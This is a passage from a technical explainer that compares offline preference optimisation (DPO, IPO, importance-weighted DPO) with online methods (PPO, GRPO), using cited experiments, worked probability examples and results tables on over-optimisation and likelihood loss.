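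Without an artificial bias, the gains over DPO were small. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble version won 65.8% of comparisons against the initial model, and DPO won 64.2%. When DPO was compared directly with distillation from a single reward model, each won 48.2% of the time.

### The same loss on recorded and fresh responses

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF. In their example, the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and a third response 0. The only comparison in the data ranks the first response above the second. A policy that assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 minimises the DPO loss, because it gives the rejected response zero probability. PPO's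 KL penalty rules this policy out, as in the example of Song and colleagues.

The difference again depends on the reference model giving the third response zero probability. If it gave the three responses 49%, 49% and 2% instead, RLHF could also make the third response nine times as likely as the first. At β = 0.1, the reward model would only have to rate the third response 0.54 higher than the first.

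Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each. Both the reward model and DPO overrated some responses that were missing from the preference data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 11% to 23%, while PPO kept such responses unlikely and found the best policy. The KL penalty on PPO's own samples limited the effect of the reward model's errors.

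In larger tests on dialogue and programming, PPO beat DPO every time. The researchers attribute PPO's results partly to large batches, normalised reward signals and a reference model that slowly follows the trained one. DPO had none of these, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freshly sampled responses.

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of fresh sampling. It compared offline and online training using the same IPO loss. The offline version trained on the recorded pairs. The online version drew two responses from the current model at each step, and a preference model trained on the same recorded pairs chose the winner, so both versions relied on the same human judgements. A stronger "gold" preference model evaluated the results on four datasets, covering summaries,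 chat, helpfulness and harmlessness.

Both versions improved at first and then got worse as their KL divergence from the starting model grew. At the same divergence, the online version was generally better, and its best result was higher on all four datasets, most clearly for summaries and helpfulness. The online version used one fixed setting without extensive tuning, while the offline results pooled many settings, so tuning didn't give the online version an advantage.

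New samples help even without new judgements, possibly because they apply the reward to whatever the model has begun to write. The preference model then evaluates an unseen response more often as its probability rises. In the earlier three-token example, DPO raised a token outside the data from 10% to 51%, although that token did not appear in the offline loss. If training instead drew pairs of tokens from the model, 18% of the pairs would compare that token with a different one at the start, and 50% would do so once its probability had reached 51%.

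Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **More varied data.** Sampling from a changing model yields a wider range of responses, but they found that this did not convincingly explain the gap.
- **Better responses in the data.** The quality of the recorded responses did not convincingly explain it either. Offline training did improve when the responses came from a model close to the starting policy.
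- **More accurate ranking.** The offline models ranked pairs better than the online models did, yet wrote worse responses. Ranking accuracy and writing quality showed little correlation.
- **Loss function and model size.** The gap remained with losses that don't compare two responses, and with larger models.

The first result is consistent with the coverage theory, because Tang and colleagues asked whether the online data were more diverse overall, while the theory concerns how well the data cover a particular policy. Even a diverse dataset can cover that policy poorly. The benefit of data from a model close to the starting policy also fits the theory.

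The result on ranking agrees with the training sweeps, in which accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor predictor of the win rate. Over-fitting to the pairs is also unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the models that ranked responses more accurately wrote worse ones.

Fisch and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues (2024), among others, as evidence that online methods can do better than offline ones, especially when the starting model seldom produces high-reward responses. Offline training then has to move the model far from its starting point, and the recorded pairs contain little information about the responses it produces along the way. All the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and Tang and colleagues note that they did not use the strongest models of the time.

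### Imitating fresh samples by reweighting old ones

Sampling during training takes a lot of compute, so Nguyen and colleagues tried to imitate it with recorded pairs. They weight each pair by the ratio of its current probability to its original one. This makes the loss equal on average to the loss on fresh pairs, provided the current and reference models can produce the same responses.

However, reweighting cannot bring a response into the loss if nobody has compared it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of reweighting to a fall in the average weight as the recorded responses lost probability during training. Fewer and fewer pairs then influenced the model, and training nearly stopped by itself. On the Reddit summaries with β = 0.01, the model settled at a KL divergence of about 30. Here the fall in likelihood slowed training, which is hard to reconcile with the view that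 it always does harm.

Their comparison, on Llama-3.2-3B, also included DPO with an added fine-tuning loss to keep the preferred responses likely. This version still over-optimised on the summaries with β = 0.01, peaking after 30% to 40% of the data, as did the other methods that over-optimised. The results after one epoch of training on dialogue and general instructions were as follows.

| Method | Dialogue win rate (GPT-4) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench |
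|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with fine-tuning loss | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

The fine-tuning loss didn't help on any of the three tests, although it should have if lost likelihood were the main cause of the damage. But the comparison covers win rates and KL divergence, so it can't show how much likelihood the added loss preserved.

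### Pushing down fresh responses

Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of bad responses, which could lower the probability of good ones too, even when all the responses are freshly sampled. This possibility is easy to examine in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and a reward model or an automatic check scores them. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

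Suppose one response out of four is correct and scores 1, and the others score 0. The advantages are +0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for each of the others. In the notation of gradient entanglement, a small step changes the log-probability of the correct response in proportion to

$$0.75\,\|g_w\|^2 - 0.25\sum_{j=1}^{3}\langle g_w, g_j\rangle.$$

This is negative when the average inner product with the three wrong responses exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. DPO has the same condition for a single pair, so fresh sampling doesn't remove entanglement. It may even increase entanglement, because one model's attempts at the same problem tend to be alike. Where all four responses begin with the same words, the gradient contributions from those words cancel because the advantages sum to zero. After the responses diverge, similar steps in correct and incorrect solutions can still interfere. GRPO usually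 divides the advantages by their standard deviation, but this doesn't change the sign.

Squeezing should be less of a problem with freshly sampled responses. By the threshold rule given earlier, when training pushes down the most likely token, every other token gains probability. In the earlier four-token example, the harmful push was on a token with a probability of 1%. A recorded pair applies that push every time training uses it, whereas a group of eight fresh samples would contain that token only about 8% of the time and would far more often penalise a token that was already likely.

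The larger difference is where the probability goes when a correct response becomes less likely. GRPO trains the model to raise the average score of its own responses. When correct responses score 1 and others 0, that average is the total probability of being correct. A sufficiently small step along its exact gradient cannot lower it, so if one correct response loses probability, other correct responses must gain at least as much, on average over the prompts. The DPO loss does not guarantee this. In the bag-of-words example, it improved at every step even as nonsense responses came to dominate.

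In practice, training estimates the gradient from only a few samples and takes steps that are not tiny, so harmful falls in likelihood remain possible. The token score in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) is meant to detect them.

Training on fresh samples can reverse such a fall as long as the model still writes the correct response sometimes. If the chance of a correct response is 20%, a group of eight samples contains no correct response about 17% of the time. At 1%, this happens about 92% of the time. Every response in such a group has the same score, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. The fall can then persist because the model rarely produces the response that would reverse it.

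### Which errors new samples can correct

Over-optimisation comes from optimising a proxy estimated from limited judgements, whether or not a method uses a separate reward model. The two kinds of method differ in what the proxy is and when they apply it to responses that nobody has compared.

| | Reward model with reinforcement learning | Offline direct alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The reward model's score | The loss on the recorded pairs |
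| When an unseen response gets a score that affects training | When the model writes it | Never |
| How an unseen response gains probability | The reward model rates it highly, or training on similar responses favours it | Training on the recorded responses favours it as a side effect |

Offline training can make a response likely even though no explicit or implicit reward initially justified it. Sampling fresh responses during training exposes this error, because once the model starts to generate the response, a reward model can score it and training can lower its likelihood again. The likelihood of the preferred response may then recover too, even without a loss term to protect it.

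Sampling doesn't correct a mistake in the reward model. In the coverage example, the reward model overrated response C, and the optimal policy gave it a probability of 75%. Drawing more samples of C and scoring them with the same model would repeat the mistake. Errors of this kind are one reason the online runs of Tang and colleagues also eventually got worse.

Correcting it requires new judgements, and the model's own samples are a good source of pairs to judge. In the original data, about 4 pairs in 100 compared C with another response. If people judged pairs drawn from the over-optimised policy instead, about 38 in 100 would.
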